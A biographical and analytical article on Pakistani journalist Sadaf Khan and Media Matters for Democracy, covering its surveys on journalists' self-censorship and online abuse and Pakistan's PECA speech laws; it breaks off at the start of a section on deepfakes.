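# Sadaf Khan, Pakistani journalist and co-founder of Media Matters for Democracy

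## The founding of Media Matters for Democracy and Khan's roles there

Sadaf Khan is a Pakistani journalist who co-founded Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD), an Islamabad non-profit that trains journalists, studies threats to the press and campaigns on internet regulation. MMfD is unrelated to the American group Media Matters for America. Khan has also edited Digital Rights Monitor (DRM), MMfD's news site on internet policy and digital rights, such as online privacy and free expression. Most of her public work concerns censorship, the abuse of journalists and laws on online speech.

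### Pakistan's press around 2014

Private television news was still a young industry in Pakistan when Media Matters for Democracy began. In a policy briefing on the 2013 elections, BBC Media Action, the BBC's development charity, described Pakistan's media as "transformed in a little over a decade". Geo was the biggest network, and Hamid Mir was arguably its most prominent anchor. Mir had escaped a bomb under his car in November 2012. In April 2014 attackers shot him six times, but he survived, according to *Letter from Islamabad*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

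MMfD's newsroom archive, which opens with *Registrations are now open*, includes a June 2017 count of 120 journalists dead in 17 years, most of them deliberately targeted. Later that year, MMfD reported that 20 journalists and media workers had been killed in Karachi. Sixteen had been deliberately targeted, and no one had been punished for 14 of the deaths. In a foreword to Mughal and Nizamani's *Violence, Journalism and Elections* (2018), Khan identified 2007 and 2012, each the year before a general election, as exceptionally bloody.

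Militants were one source of danger to journalists, and remained so well after 2014. In October 2017 gunmen killed Haroon Khan, a television and newspaper journalist, outside his home in the north-western city of Swabi. An email in the name of a Pakistani Taliban spokesman claimed responsibility. That same week, Media Matters for Democracy warned of a threat to journalists in Balochistan from the United Balochistan Army, a banned armed group.

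State pressure could also be much less open. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2014), a senior member of a newspaper's editorial staff described how instructions from "the establishment", the usual Pakistani term for the military leadership and its allies, reached the newsroom during that year's political standoff in Islamabad. The orders went first to the chief executive, who passed them to the editor or the head of the national desk, who passed them on. Reporters who received them this way would have experienced political pressure as their employer's policy.

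### How MMfD began

Khan's author notes start with MMfD and list no earlier employer, so her career before December 2014 remains undocumented.

The career of Asad Baig, the other founder whose name is on record, is much better documented. He trained as a computer engineer and joined Geo News in 2004. According to his Media Matters for Democracy biography, he was first drawn to the media as "a technological wonder". He spent nearly a decade producing news, shows and outside broadcasts for two of the country's biggest channels. He then set up the Pakistan media programme of the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, and managed it for four years. The biography gives no dates for that job, but if he worked in television until about 2013 and then spent four years at the foundation, he would have left around 2017. The foundation job therefore probably overlapped with either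 his television work or the first years of MMfD.

MMfD dates its start to December 2014. According to its fifth-anniversary post (Media Matters for Democracy, 2019), it began in a guest room with a crew of three and a grant that barely covered the first three workbenches. It then moved to a shared space, to a first office and later to another. The post puts the staff at fifteen by 2019. It gives the starting crew as three people but a paragraph later calls them "a team of five", and it names none of them.

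Sources differ on who founded MMfD. The organisation's own history, in *About the Team*, credits only "a group of journalists". Its biography of Baig calls him "the founder", as do the author notes for his columns in *The News* and the note accompanying *Stories by Asad Baig* in the newspaper *Dawn*. The note to Khan's article *Safety for digital natives* (2022) calls her "a co-founder".

These descriptions are compatible if, as seems most likely, several people started the organisation and Baig was the most prominent of them. Khan calls herself a co-founder, and MMfD did too in a 2020 headline, *Media Matters for Democracy's Co-Founder Sadaf Khan writes an open letter*. MMfD called Baig "MMfD Founder" in a February 2023 notice and "Co-Founder" in another notice in the same archive, for an online discussion of climate change. No public list establishes who the other founders were.

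### Khan's titles and Baig's

Khan's earliest dated title is from May 2018, when the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of internet-rights groups, quoted her as "MMfD Programmes Director" while reporting on MMfD's survey of self-censorship among journalists. Two months later she signed the foreword to Mughal and Nizamani's report as "Co Founder / Director". She may have changed jobs in between, or the two titles may describe the same job.

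In September 2019, Media Matters for Democracy (2019) introduced Khan as its co-founder and "the editor of Digital Rights Monitor". *The News on Sunday* called her the site's managing editor in June 2022, and the undated author note on her *Reporting on religious minorities*, published on the site, gives the same title. She may well still hold that position, but June 2022 is the last firm date for it.

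Every MMfD notice that gives Baig a title, from at least October 2020 to December 2024, lists him as executive director. He also heads the Media Lab, an incubator for digital media start-ups, according to the author note to his *The Outrage Machine*. His role overlaps with Khan's only at DRM, as his note in *The News* describes him as "the editor of Digital Rights Monitor". He and Khan could have been editor and managing editor at the same time, but neither person's notes explain how they divided the job.

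In September 2019 Sadaf Khan wrote to the prime minister, Imran Khan, asking him to speed up a data protection bill after a run of thefts and leaks. In June 2020 she wrote to the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, about its feedback form on the government's new rules for social media. She objected to the exercise itself because it did not address the main demand of civil society groups, that the government formally withdraw the rules. She also edited and reviewed MMfD research. IGF (2019) listed her as one of four MMfD organisers of a workshop on digital media policy at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and Baig as a speaker on how South Asian journalists use social media and the threats they meet there.

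Baig appears more often as a trainer and public face. He led sessions on political disinformation in Pakistani newsrooms in 2023 and a workshop on digital skills in Sri Lanka in May 2024. But he and Khan did not strictly divide training and policy work between them. After the government took news channels off the air and blocked social media during a protest in November 2017, Baig and the lawyer Umar Gilani challenged the blackout in court.

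### What the organisation does

MMfD works in media development, which aims to strengthen journalism as an institution through training, research, safety support and policy advocacy. Training is the best documented part of its work. In October and November 2023, ahead of a general election, 105 journalists attended its two-day sessions on election reporting and disinformation in Karachi, Lahore, Islamabad and Peshawar; by MMfD's count, 54 were women and 51 were men. Other courses have been smaller and longer, such as a five-day residential camp in Murree in December 2017, where ten journalists studied data analysis and investigative methods.

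Attendance figures like these show reach but give little evidence of whether anyone's reporting changed. Baig acknowledged part of this problem when he told Synergyzer that newsrooms could not fully absorb what one staff member brought back from an outside course, so MMfD began to train whole newsrooms instead. It taught a course on political disinformation at seven newsrooms at the start of 2023, and later held a one-day training for the election and fact-checking teams at Geo News. MMfD also kept the older format. It trained the 105 journalists later in 2023, and in May 2025 it again invited individual journalists to register for a refresher course, which now covered AI-altered images.

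Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) lists a digital safety helpdesk for journalists across Pakistan but gives no figures for how many have used it or for what. Charahgar, a related legal aid centre that opened in 2018, advises and defends journalists and bloggers who face threats or prosecution, particularly under the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, Pakistan's main cybercrime law. In June 2020, MMfD launched Dastgir, which offered free counselling to up to 150 journalists and their families through a telemedicine app.

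MMfD's first fact-checking venture was Sachee Khabar ("factual news"), a Twitter account that checked claims circulating on social media. MMfD launched a more ambitious successor, Facter, in Islamabad on 2 February 2024, days before the election. Facter gathers verified material from several news organisations so that newsrooms can use checks others have already made. As part of the preparation, MMfD and the French embassy held a two-day event in Karachi in December 2023, where participants practised digital investigation.

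MMfD founded and runs the Women in Media Alliance for women in the profession. The alliance has more than 120 members. In May 2020, after a quick survey of needs, the alliance and Charahgar jointly began offering legal help to women in media who faced harassment at work. Thirty journalists also took part in a series of training sessions for alliance members on how to report sexual and gender-based violence.

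MMfD also lobbies, by its own account with some results. In January 2018 MMfD, the Digital Rights Foundation and the Pakistan Press Foundation petitioned the Senate to take account of women journalists and online dangers in a planned bill on journalists' safety. MMfD later reported that the Senate sub-committee had accepted digital attacks, intimidation and surveillance as serious threats to journalists. In March 2020 it announced that it had got the American online magazines *Slate* and *Gizmodo* unblocked in Pakistan.

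### Digital Rights Monitor

DRM, the site that Khan edits, grew out of a campaign by Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD) to interest ordinary reporters in digital rights, which most of them did not cover. During 2017 MMfD published a field guide to internet rights and held orientation sessions for journalists and television presenters in Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad. It also opened a Twitter helpline where reporters on deadline could ask about internet laws. MMfD launched DRM on 18 October 2017, announcing it as Pakistan's first news portal on digital rights, with original reporting and a library of resources. It said it aimed to "politicise" the debate and bring it into the mainstream.

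DRM is therefore a newsroom inside an advocacy group. In March 2020 Hija Kamran, a programme manager at MMfD, wrote an article for the site on Pakistan's unequal access to the internet during the Covid-19 pandemic. MMfD then issued a notice presenting her article as its own warning to the government. The site also reprints opinion columns that Khan and Baig wrote for national newspapers. DRM openly names MMfD as its parent in its description of itself. Still, an argument that appears both on DRM and in an MMfD statement comes from only one source.

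### International memberships

MMfD was a member of the APC network by May 2018. APC later publicised the self-censorship survey outside Pakistan. In August 2019, MMfD published a joint statement with APC condemning India's shutdown of communications in Jammu and Kashmir. In September 2023, MMfD, APC and IFEX, a global network of free-expression groups, held a three-day meeting in Bangkok on misinformation aimed at women journalists and human rights defenders. It was the first regional consultation MMfD had organised.

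The second affiliation is with the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), an international network of organisations that support journalism. GFMD's entry, *Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD)*, largely follows MMfD's description of itself and likewise does not name the journalists who founded it. Exchange between members is much of what such a network offers. For instance, GFMD's *Gender Equality in Media Regulation* (2022) describes a 90-minute online meeting in May 2022 where member organisations presented their research and practical work on how regulation can support equality in the media.

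MMfD holds both memberships. Khan's author notes list no personal post or fellowship with either network, and the Internet Governance Forum programme listed her name beside MMfD's.

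## Studies of censorship and abuse of journalists, 2018 to 2021

Between May 2018 and January 2021 MMfD issued five publications on censorship and the abuse of journalists. Khan edited the first three, all from 2018, and signed their forewords. MMfD's announcements of the last two studies do not mention her, though she later cited the 2019 results in public.

### The 2018 survey of self-censorship

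Waqas Naeem led the first study, *Surrendering to Silence* (2018), and Khan and Baig shared the credit for editing and review. The study defined self-censorship as restraint over one's own speech, at work or in private, to avoid backlash, persecution or other threats "or for some perceived benefit". The last clause makes this wider than the usual meaning of holding back out of fear, because it covers a reporter who drops a story to please an editor as well as one who drops it after a death threat.

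In the foreword, Khan wrote that MMfD's staff had grown uneasy at hushed conversations about stories that reporters never submitted. She wrote that if she had to name one turning point, it would be the December 2014 attack on the Army Public School in Peshawar, after which the media's narrative shifted subtly. Journalists, she added, were now talking in hints even off the record. She said she wanted to create "a baseline" for more comprehensive research.

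Naeem used snowball sampling, in which early participants pass a questionnaire on to people they know. MMfD's staff, along with journalists and unions they had worked with, suggested the first recipients. MMfD also posted the form on its social media accounts and in online groups for journalists. Of the 156 people who filled it in, about half were aged 21 to 30, three-quarters came from Islamabad, Lahore or Karachi, and a third were women.

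In Media Matters for Democracy's *88% Pakistani journalists self censor in professional and 79% in personal settings* (2018), 138 of the 156 journalists surveyed (88%) said they had censored their own reporting at least once, and 123 (79%) had held back personal views online. About 64% were very likely to withhold information about the security establishment, and 62% about religion. Political parties seemed a safer subject, as 64% said they were unlikely to censor information about them.

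The 138 who had censored their work considered a list of possible reasons. Eight in ten cited their news organisation's policies, and as many cited the sensitivity of the information. Only 52% cited the threat of physical harm to themselves or their families. About six in ten wanted to protect Pakistan's image, so some may have seen self-censorship as a duty.

Naeem warned against taking the answer about employers at face value, because publishers may be relaying pressure from the military, religious groups or advertisers. Naeem cited a 2014 newsroom account of orders that came down through the chief executive, and an example involving an advertiser. In April 2017, a stage collapsed at a television show in a housing scheme owned by Bahria Town, a developer that spends heavily on television advertising. The collapse injured at least 100 people, but most news channels did not report it.

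Nearly two-thirds of the respondents said they had faced attacks, threats or intimidation over their work or opinions. Of these, 94% had self-censored, compared with 79% of the others. The gap suggests that threats lead journalists to self-censor, but personal experience of threats cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate was also high among those who had not faced any.

About half of the respondents had tried to get around the problem. Most of them passed the information to another reporter, and others published without a byline or under a pseudonym.

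### The double bind

In July 2018 MMfD published the answers of the 54 women in the survey separately, in *Women Journalists & the Double Bind* (Lodhi, 2018). Annam Lodhi was the researcher, and Khan was the only editor.

In her foreword, which sets out the publication's argument, Khan wrote that Pakistani families teach women to keep dissenting opinions to themselves for the sake of harmony, so self-censorship is "second nature" before a woman enters a newsroom. Women journalists then face outside pressure to keep quiet about sensitive matters, which makes them vulnerable both as women and as journalists. Khan added that because so few women work in Pakistan's news media, the public loses a larger share of what women might have reported when they stay silent.

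At work, 87% of the women and 89% of the men had censored themselves, although women should have done so more than men if the two pressures simply added up. Online, 83% of the women had held back personal views, compared with about 76% of the men, a figure implied by the overall total. With only 54 women in the sample, this gap could easily be due to chance. Women were slightly less likely than the sample as a whole to report attacks or threats, at 59% against 64%.

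Khan's argument could still be right despite these figures. Men and women may stay silent equally often for different reasons, and the survey could not reach women whom the same pressures had kept out of journalism or driven out of it. But that leaves Khan's account of how women grow up in Pakistan as the main evidence for the double bind. She called the research a "mere glance" at a more complex picture and said it did not claim to be conclusive.

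### Threats before the 2018 election

Khan also edited a record of incidents that month. Mughal and Nizamani searched published reports for attacks and threats that occurred between April and June 2018, just before the general election. They found 28 cases: 11 physical attacks, five cases of censorship, five of harassment, three of blocking, two abductions, one arrest and one legal action.

Some of the cases show how an employer's policy could work in practice. *The News* did not publish a column by the television host Talat Hussain, partly about systematic censorship, after he refused to change it. Another of its columnists, Mosharraf Zaidi, had an article turned down for the first time in ten years. Geo and several other channels muted parts of a speech by former prime minister Nawaz Sharif to comply with a court order.

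Khan wrote in the foreword that the report deliberately documented the situation without analysing it, because "unbiased archiving" mattered most at that point. This restriction was sensible so close to an election, when any explanation would probably have sounded partisan. She partly departed from it in the same foreword, where she blamed two decades of impunity, governments that failed to stand by the media and an industry too divided to defend itself.

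She also wrote that the threats were increasing, but the count cannot confirm this because it has nine cases in April, eleven in May and eight in June, with no comparable figures from an earlier period. The cases are also loosely selected, and include the blocking of a political party's website and a burglary at a journalist's home for which the list gives no motive. The list is more useful as a record of individual cases than as a measure of danger. Khan later edited a review of the whole year by Rana, Raza and Naeem (2019), *Pakistan state of media and digital freedoms report in 2018*.

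### Online abuse and the 2019 survey

The next study, *Hostile Bytes* by Hija Kamran (2019), dealt with online violence, MMfD's term for abuse through digital channels, including harassment, threats, blackmail and coordinated campaigns. Kamran surveyed 110 women journalists online and interviewed nine who used social media frequently. She was also the spokesperson at the launch in November 2019.

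Ninety-five per cent of the women journalists surveyed said that online violence affected their professional choices, and 77% self-censored to counter it, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *95% women journalists say online violence has an impact on professional choices* (2019). Three in ten had experienced serious crimes such as blackmail or incitement to violence against them. The 2018 survey found that 87% of women self-censored, but it asked about self-censorship for any reason, so the two figures do not show a fall.

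Digital Watch's *A study of online violence against women journalists* reports that 59 of 110 respondents said abusers frequently targeted their private lives and character. Digital Rights Monitor reported MMfD's conclusion that participants were dissatisfied with how social media companies handled their complaints, but Digital Watch's figures show that 30% were not satisfied, while 41% were somewhat satisfied and 6% very satisfied. Trust in the police and other law enforcement agencies was very low. In the interviews, women said that it had helped to talk to colleagues who had been through the same thing.

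### The protest of August 2020

On 12 August 2020 a group of women journalists and commentators published a joint statement about abuse on social media. It had 16 signatures when Dawn published *Women journalists demand protection from 'vicious' social media attacks* (2020) that day, and eventually 165, some of them from organisations. The women wrote that government officials instigated the attacks and that Twitter accounts declaring loyalty to the ruling party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), then amplified them. The targets were women who had criticised the government, especially over its handling of the pandemic. Attackers had published their personal details, doctored their pictures and threatened them with sexual violence. The signatories asked the government to restrain its members, tell supporters to stop and hold the responsible officials to account.

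Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, an opposition leader who chaired the National Assembly's human rights committee, invited them to testify. On 18 August about two dozen women spoke for some four hours, according to *As ruling party fans spew online abuse* (2020), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). In *Attacks won't silence us* (2020), Shamsi recalled the shocked silence when the journalist Mehmal Sarfraz asked a member of parliament to read a message she had received. The talk show host Asma Shirazi said people had twice broken into her house to harass her, according to Dawn's *Parliamentary body hears complaints of women journalists* (2020).

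According to The News' *Harassment of women journalists complaints to be sent to FIA, says Bilawal*, Bhutto Zardari said he would refer complaints to the Federal Investigation Agency and call officials from the Information Ministry and the military's public relations arm. He also said his party would go to court if the women got no justice. Some women told CPJ that the abuse had increased since the hearing. In late August an aide to the prime minister publicly questioned the integrity of Sarfraz and another organiser, Benazir Shah, and more abuse followed. On 7 September more than 150 women journalists issued a second statement, *Together Against Digital Abuse*, according to IFJ's *Pakistan* (2020). This time they complained about supporters of all parties and about state institutions.

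Khan supported the protest publicly from the first day. In a statement of solidarity from Media Matters for Democracy (2020), she objected to the word "trolling" because it played down the violence of the threats. She also said MMfD's studies from the previous year had shown a "direct link" between online abuse and self-censorship. The 2019 survey partly supports this claim. Most of the women said they held back because of abuse, and people usually have some idea why they kept quiet. But they were describing their own motives, and Kamran had no comparison group of women who had not been abused.

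Khan was more cautious about who was behind the accounts. She told CPJ that most displayed PTI's symbol or a picture of the prime minister, Imran Khan, but that she could not tell whether the party sponsored them. The name Sadaf Khan appears thirtieth among the signatories of the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Joint Statement* (2020). The list gives no affiliation, but this is probably her, given her public support. CPJ does not mention her as a witness at the hearing.

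### The second "Double Bind" study

In January 2021 MMfD reused the title "Double Bind" for a separate study of how online harassment leads women journalists to censor themselves. The study drew on a new online survey of 124 women and interviews with veteran journalists (Media Matters for Democracy, 2021). Respondents most often named online violence as the main reason they limited their journalism and personal expression. Nine in ten said they were more likely to face such violence if they did not censor themselves.

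MMfD compared the answers with those of the 54 women in the 2018 survey, which Khan had called a baseline.

| | All 156 journalists, 2018 | The 54 women among them | 124 women, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censored in their journalism | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| Withheld personal views online | 79% | 83% | 93% |
| Faced attacks, threats or similar abuse | 64% | 59% | about 70% |
| Thought self-censorship had increased | 72% | 80% | about 80% |

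The first three figures for women all rose, but the samples are too small to establish a trend. Even if MMfD had drawn both groups at random, the margin of error on each difference would be roughly 10 to 15 points, and none of the rises exceeds its margin. The 2018 question about threats covered attacks and intimidation, while the later figure includes harassment, a broader term. A survey about online harassment is also likely to attract women who have experienced it.

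### How far the surveys can be trusted

The best-known figure, 88% of 156 journalists, cannot be used to estimate the rate for all Pakistani journalists because MMfD's respondents volunteered, mostly through its own contacts and social media. A random sample of that size with the same result would have a margin of error of about five points, which would put the rate for the whole profession between roughly 83% and 93%.

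Naeem chose snowball sampling partly to reach a "hidden population of self-censoring journalists", which would push the figure up. But the form asked for respondents' names, so frightened people may have stayed away or answered less frankly, which would lower it. The sample included nobody from Balochi-language media, although Balochistan is among the most dangerous places in Pakistan to report from.

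Naeem acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative. The questionnaire left out the courts as a possible source of pressure. It also did not ask how often people censored themselves, so a reporter who once cut a sentence counts the same as one who drops stories every week. The survey is more useful for the reasons journalists gave than for estimating what share of the profession self-censors.

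Others often repeated the numbers without these cautions. The Pakistan edition of the *Media Influence Matrix* presented a share of the 2018 respondents as "Nearly 88% of Pakistan's journalists". Dawn's *95pc women journalists say online violence impacts their work* (2019) applied the answers of 110 women to all the country's women journalists.

Reports on MMfD's own site, Digital Rights Monitor, were also imprecise. The site introduced the 2019 study as showing that all women journalists in Pakistan face online violence. The following year, Kamran (2020), in *Women journalists demand immediate end to online harassment in a joint statement*, wrote that 93% of the women surveyed in 2018 thought it important to self-censor to deal with abuse and harassment. Lodhi had reported the same figure for self-censorship but had not given abuse and harassment as the reason.

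CPJ used the 2019 survey better by setting its figures beside named cases, though it did not give the sample size. It reported that 30% of the women had turned down an assignment for fear of online violence and 60% had refrained from sharing their work. Ramsha Jahangir stopped promoting her cover story for *Dawn*'s weekend magazine because of the abuse it brought her, and Benazir Shah shut down her Twitter account. These cases illustrate the behaviour the respondents described, but they do not make the percentages more representative.

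### Press conditions in 2026

More recent figures from abroad are lower. According to UN Women's *The goal is silence* (2026), 45% of women journalists and media professionals surveyed for the agency's *Tipping Point* report said they self-censored on social media to avoid abuse, and almost 22% said they did so at work. The closest Pakistani figure is the 77% from 2019. Pakistan may well be worse than average, but differences in how the surveys recruited participants and worded questions could account for much of the gap.

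The press freedom group Freedom Network counts incidents within Pakistan. *Regulatory Repression of Freedom of Expression* (Rehmat and Khattak, 2026) documents 129 violations against journalists between May 2025 and March 2026. Press clubs, unions, employers, or the journalists and their families helped verify them. This is stronger evidence that particular incidents happened than a volunteer survey provides, but it leaves out the stories that nobody dared to write. Naeem pointed out in 2018 that attacks may fall because journalists have learned to keep quiet.

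The incidents suggest that pressure on journalists has shifted toward legal action. Legal action or the threat of it made up 58 of the 129 cases, and state authorities were responsible for 82. MMfD's 2018 list had eleven physical attacks and one legal action among its 28 cases. The comparison is rough because the two lists use different categories and MMfD did not count legal threats separately. Still, Rehmat and Khattak identify PECA, the cybercrime law, as the most consequential restriction on journalists in 2025 and 2026.

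## Khan's commentary on speech law, online harm and deepfakes since 2022

### The 2022 ordinance

On 20 February 2022 President Arif Alvi amended PECA by ordinance, avoiding a vote in parliament. Two days later, in *PECA, the powerful, and the petty*, published in *The News*, Khan (2022) attacked the new version of Section 20, the part of the law that deals with false statements about people.

*Offences against Dignity of a Natural Person*, from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province's cyber emergency centre (KPCERC), reproduces the original wording of Section 20. The section made it a crime to intentionally publish information online that the publisher knew was false, if it intimidated someone or harmed their reputation or privacy. Only a "natural person", meaning a human being, could be the victim. A court could impose up to three years in prison, a fine of up to one million rupees, or both. Licensed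 broadcasters were exempt.

According to Dawn's *President promulgates ordinance to regulate social media* (2022), the ordinance raised the maximum prison term to five years and widened the definition of a "person" to include companies, associations and any body set up by the government. State bodies could now complain of defamation, and any member of the public could complain on behalf of a public figure or office holder. The offence became cognisable, so police could arrest a suspect without a warrant, and non-bailable, so the suspect no longer had a right to bail. Courts were to finish trials within six months if possible and send the high court monthly progress reports. The ordinance also ended the exemption for television programmes, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law.

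### Khan's argument

Khan's first objection was to the government's use of an ordinance, which she saw as a sign of how badly it wanted to keep other parties out of a debate about political speech. A coalition of civil society groups made much the same complaint that day in Digital Rights Foundation's *Civil Society Strongly Condemns the Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Ordinance, 2022* (2022).

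Khan argued that PECA did not separate news from opinion, and that opinions are subjective by nature, in answer to the defence that the law punished only false statements. She also wrote that reports the government dismissed as fake news had repeatedly proved correct, though she gave no examples.

Khan did not mention that Section 20 applied only if the speaker knew the information was false, which on paper protects honest mistakes and most opinions. But that protection applies at trial, and under the ordinance a suspect could spend months in jail before a court decided what they had known. Her argument is therefore stronger against the new arrest powers than against the definition of the offence. She also overstated those powers when she wrote that people could face arrest "without a chance of bail", because a Pakistani court can still grant bail for a non-bailable offence.

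Khan also argued that the change was unnecessary, since Sections 499 and 500 of the Penal Code and the Defamation Ordinance of 2002 already provided criminal and civil penalties for defamation. She added that the known cases under Section 20 mostly involved journalists and civil society figures. She acknowledged that the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA), which enforced PECA, had not said how many cases it had opened, and that the known cases were those the accused had made public. Journalists are better placed than most people to publicise a case against them, so they may make up a smaller share of all cases.

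Finally, she argued that investigators could not cope with the number of complaints. The FIA had told the Islamabad High Court that it received 72,000 complaints under PECA in 2019, up from 1,600 in 2016. The comparison exaggerates the growth because PECA only became law in August 2016. The complaints also cover every offence in the act, not just defamation. The FIA's figure of 95 complaints a month for each investigator, or more than four every working day, is better evidence of the strain. A six-month deadline for the courts would not reduce that workload.

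Yet Khan wrote that the agency could move fast when it wanted to, citing the recent arrest of the journalist Mohsin Baig. This fits with her point about workload, since investigators with far more complaints than they can handle have to choose between them and would probably find it hard to ignore one from a government body.

### The government's case

Dawn (2022) reported that the law minister, Farogh Naseem, called the ordinance a "law to curb fake news". He said it was aimed at people who wanted to create panic and destabilise the country, not at "genuine journalists", and that even the prime minister would have no immunity from it. He defended third-party complaints by saying that a Supreme Court judge would not come forward himself, which left others free to spread lies about him. He cited abuse of former chief justice Gulzar Ahmed and rumours that the prime minister's wife had left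 home. CPJ's *Pakistan expands prison terms for online defamation to 5 years* (2022) reported him as saying that criticism would remain lawful as long as it was not fake news.

Naseem's examples concerned individuals, whom Section 20 already protected. He was right that judges can hardly answer every rumour in person, and that might justify letting someone else complain on their behalf, but it does not justify protecting a government department from defamation.

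Khan ended her article by reminding PTI, then the ruling party but in opposition by May, that nobody stays in power indefinitely. Asked earlier whether PTI wanted the law because its time was running out, Naseem had conceded that the law would "obviously not be favourable for us" in opposition.

### The ruling of April 2022

The ordinance lasted less than seven weeks. On 23 February the Islamabad High Court barred the FIA from making arrests under it, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). On 8 April Chief Justice Athar Minallah declared it unconstitutional in a case brought by journalists' unions, broadcasters and others. Dawn (2022) reported his finding that it violated the right to free expression and that the legal conditions for issuing an ordinance had not been met.

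Minallah's order struck down only part of Section 20, although Dawn also reported that he had scrapped the whole section. As quoted in The News' *PECA ordinance declared unconstitutional by IHC* (2022), the order removed the words "or harms the reputation" and the punishment attached to them. Intimidating people with false information, or harming their privacy with it, remained a crime. Minallah left complaints about reputation to the defamation laws and ordered an inquiry into "widespread abuse of powers" by the FIA's cybercrime officials.

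The ruling supported Khan's objection to the procedure and went further than she had on defamation. She had argued that other laws already made defamation a crime, but Minallah held that protecting reputations through arrest and imprisonment was unconstitutional.

In May the FIA asked the Supreme Court to restore its powers, arguing that violations would follow if Section 20 stayed inactive, according to Digital Rights Monitor. The new government withdrew the petition within hours, Dawn reported. Information minister Marriyum Aurangzeb announced the withdrawal. Her party, the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz (PML-N), had passed PECA in 2016.

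### What changed in 2025

In January 2025 a PML-N-led government brought back part of what the court had struck down, this time through parliament. The best-known addition in the *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) is Section 26A, which punishes intentionally spreading false information likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both.

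Section 26A can apply to a speaker who did not know that the information was false but had "reason to believe" it was. Khan's warning about officials who deny true reports therefore applies more strongly to this section than to Section 20, because a prosecutor could cite an official denial as the reason a journalist should have doubted a story.

The Act also provides for a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. Three of its nine members are officials who sit by virtue of their posts, and the government appoints the other six. The authority can order platforms to remove content it considers false, content "against the ideology of Pakistan", and content that casts aspersions on anyone, including judges, members of parliament and the armed forces. It can block platforms that do not comply. Appeals go to tribunals whose members the government also appoints, and then to the Supreme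 Court. A new National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency replaces the FIA's cybercrime wing.

The amendment leaves the wording of Section 20 alone but adds it to the lists of offences for which police can arrest without a warrant and bail is not a right. On the text of the law, Section 20 has changed as follows:

| | 2016 | 2022 ordinance | After the April 2022 ruling | After the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
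| Possible victims | People | People, companies and state bodies | People | People |
| Longest prison term | 3 years | 5 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Arrest without a warrant | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right to bail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Covers harm to reputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Reputation is still protected elsewhere in the Act, through the power to remove "aspersions".

The authorities have used the amended law often. Rehmat and Khattak cite 36 proceedings under PECA against at least 30 journalists up to October 2025, including a case against four women reporters over a press club's WhatsApp group. In April 2026 the interior minister told the National Assembly that the authorities had registered 187 cases of alleged fake news under the amended law. His count was not limited to journalists, so the two figures do not show what share of the cases involved them. In January 2026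 a court gave long sentences to two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, for remarks on social media. Journalism Pakistan's *State actors cited in four of five media threat cases* (2026) reports that a PECA case was among five incidents involving journalists that Freedom Network recorded for October.

Khan does not appear to have published an article on the 2025 amendment.

### Hate speech and children online

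In June 2022 Khan published two articles on consecutive days about harms that, unlike criticism of the government, she did want someone to prevent.

*Challenging hate* (Khan, 2022) marked the UN's first International Day for Countering Hate Speech. Khan argued that social media amplifies hate speech but hatred itself causes it, and that Pakistani policymakers had responded only by proposing tougher rules on online content.

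Khan's main objection was that hate speech is hard to define safely in law. What counts as hate speech depends on the political situation, so a narrow definition would miss much of it. But officials could easily misuse a broad definition against dissenters, and Pakistan has a long record of misusing laws on expression.

Two of her examples also show why she hesitated to rely on the state. In Myanmar, she wrote, local authorities created the fake accounts that incited violence. In Pakistan, the women journalists who protested in August 2020 blamed government officials for instigating the abuse. In such cases, the people enforcing a hate speech law could answer to those spreading the hate.

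As an alternative, Khan pointed to the UN's action plan on hate speech, which does not depend on new laws. It calls for monitoring and analysing hate speech, addressing its root causes, supporting victims, working with the media and using technology against online abuse. The UN wrote the plan for its own work, but she thought governments could easily adapt it. She did not say which Pakistani body should do the monitoring or who would pay for it.

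The second article was about children. Khan described an "all or nothing" attitude among Pakistani parents and teachers, who treat technology itself as the threat and call for bans on whole platforms. She thought this was unrealistic because children will use the internet anyway and need to be good at it.

She advised parents to learn how the apps work, and to treat a new account or online friend as they would a child's trip to an unfamiliar place. This could mean using parental controls or the children's version of YouTube, or sitting with a child who is researching homework. She wrote that young children need close monitoring, while older ones need more privacy and clear discussion of the risks.

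Khan was most persuasive on grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust to exploit them sexually. She argued that groomers are hard to identify and block, and that they work by persuading the child that family and friends do not understand them. A child who knows about this tactic and can talk to an adult is harder to isolate. The advice is less useful to parents who have little time or have never used the apps, and Khan did not say what to do after a crime has taken place.

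### Remedies for victims

Khan distrusted broad restrictions in all three articles. She thought they also restricted legitimate criticism, dissent or a child's ordinary use of the internet, and did not address the underlying problem. She still accepted some forms of control, and told parents to exercise a good deal of it.

This leaves a serious gap, because monitoring hate speech does not remove a threat from someone's phone, and an open conversation at home does not catch a groomer. Khan's own evidence also counts against relying on goodwill. The women who protested in August 2020 had asked political parties to adopt a code of conduct, but nearly two years later, she wrote, no party had formally committed.

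But criminal law had not helped these women much either. PECA had been in force for four years when they protested, and the women MMfD surveyed in 2019 had very little trust in the police. A better answer may be to keep narrow offences and enforce them properly. According to KPCERC's *Offences against Modesty of a Natural Person and Minor*, PECA already provides up to five years in prison for using sexually explicit images of someone to harm, blackmail or take revenge on them. A government could enforce that provision without making it a crime to defame a ministry.

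Khan's position is compatible with this, because in *Challenging hate* she objected to relying "only" on criminalisation. But she did not say which offences she would keep or how victims could get the police to act.

### Deepfakes and the Bukhari case

Sexualised deepfakes make a remedy more urgent. In *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan's women leaders*, an AFP report published by Arab News in December 2024, Khan said that people come to see a targeted woman as immoral and that "the honor of the entire family is lost". She added, "This can put them in danger."

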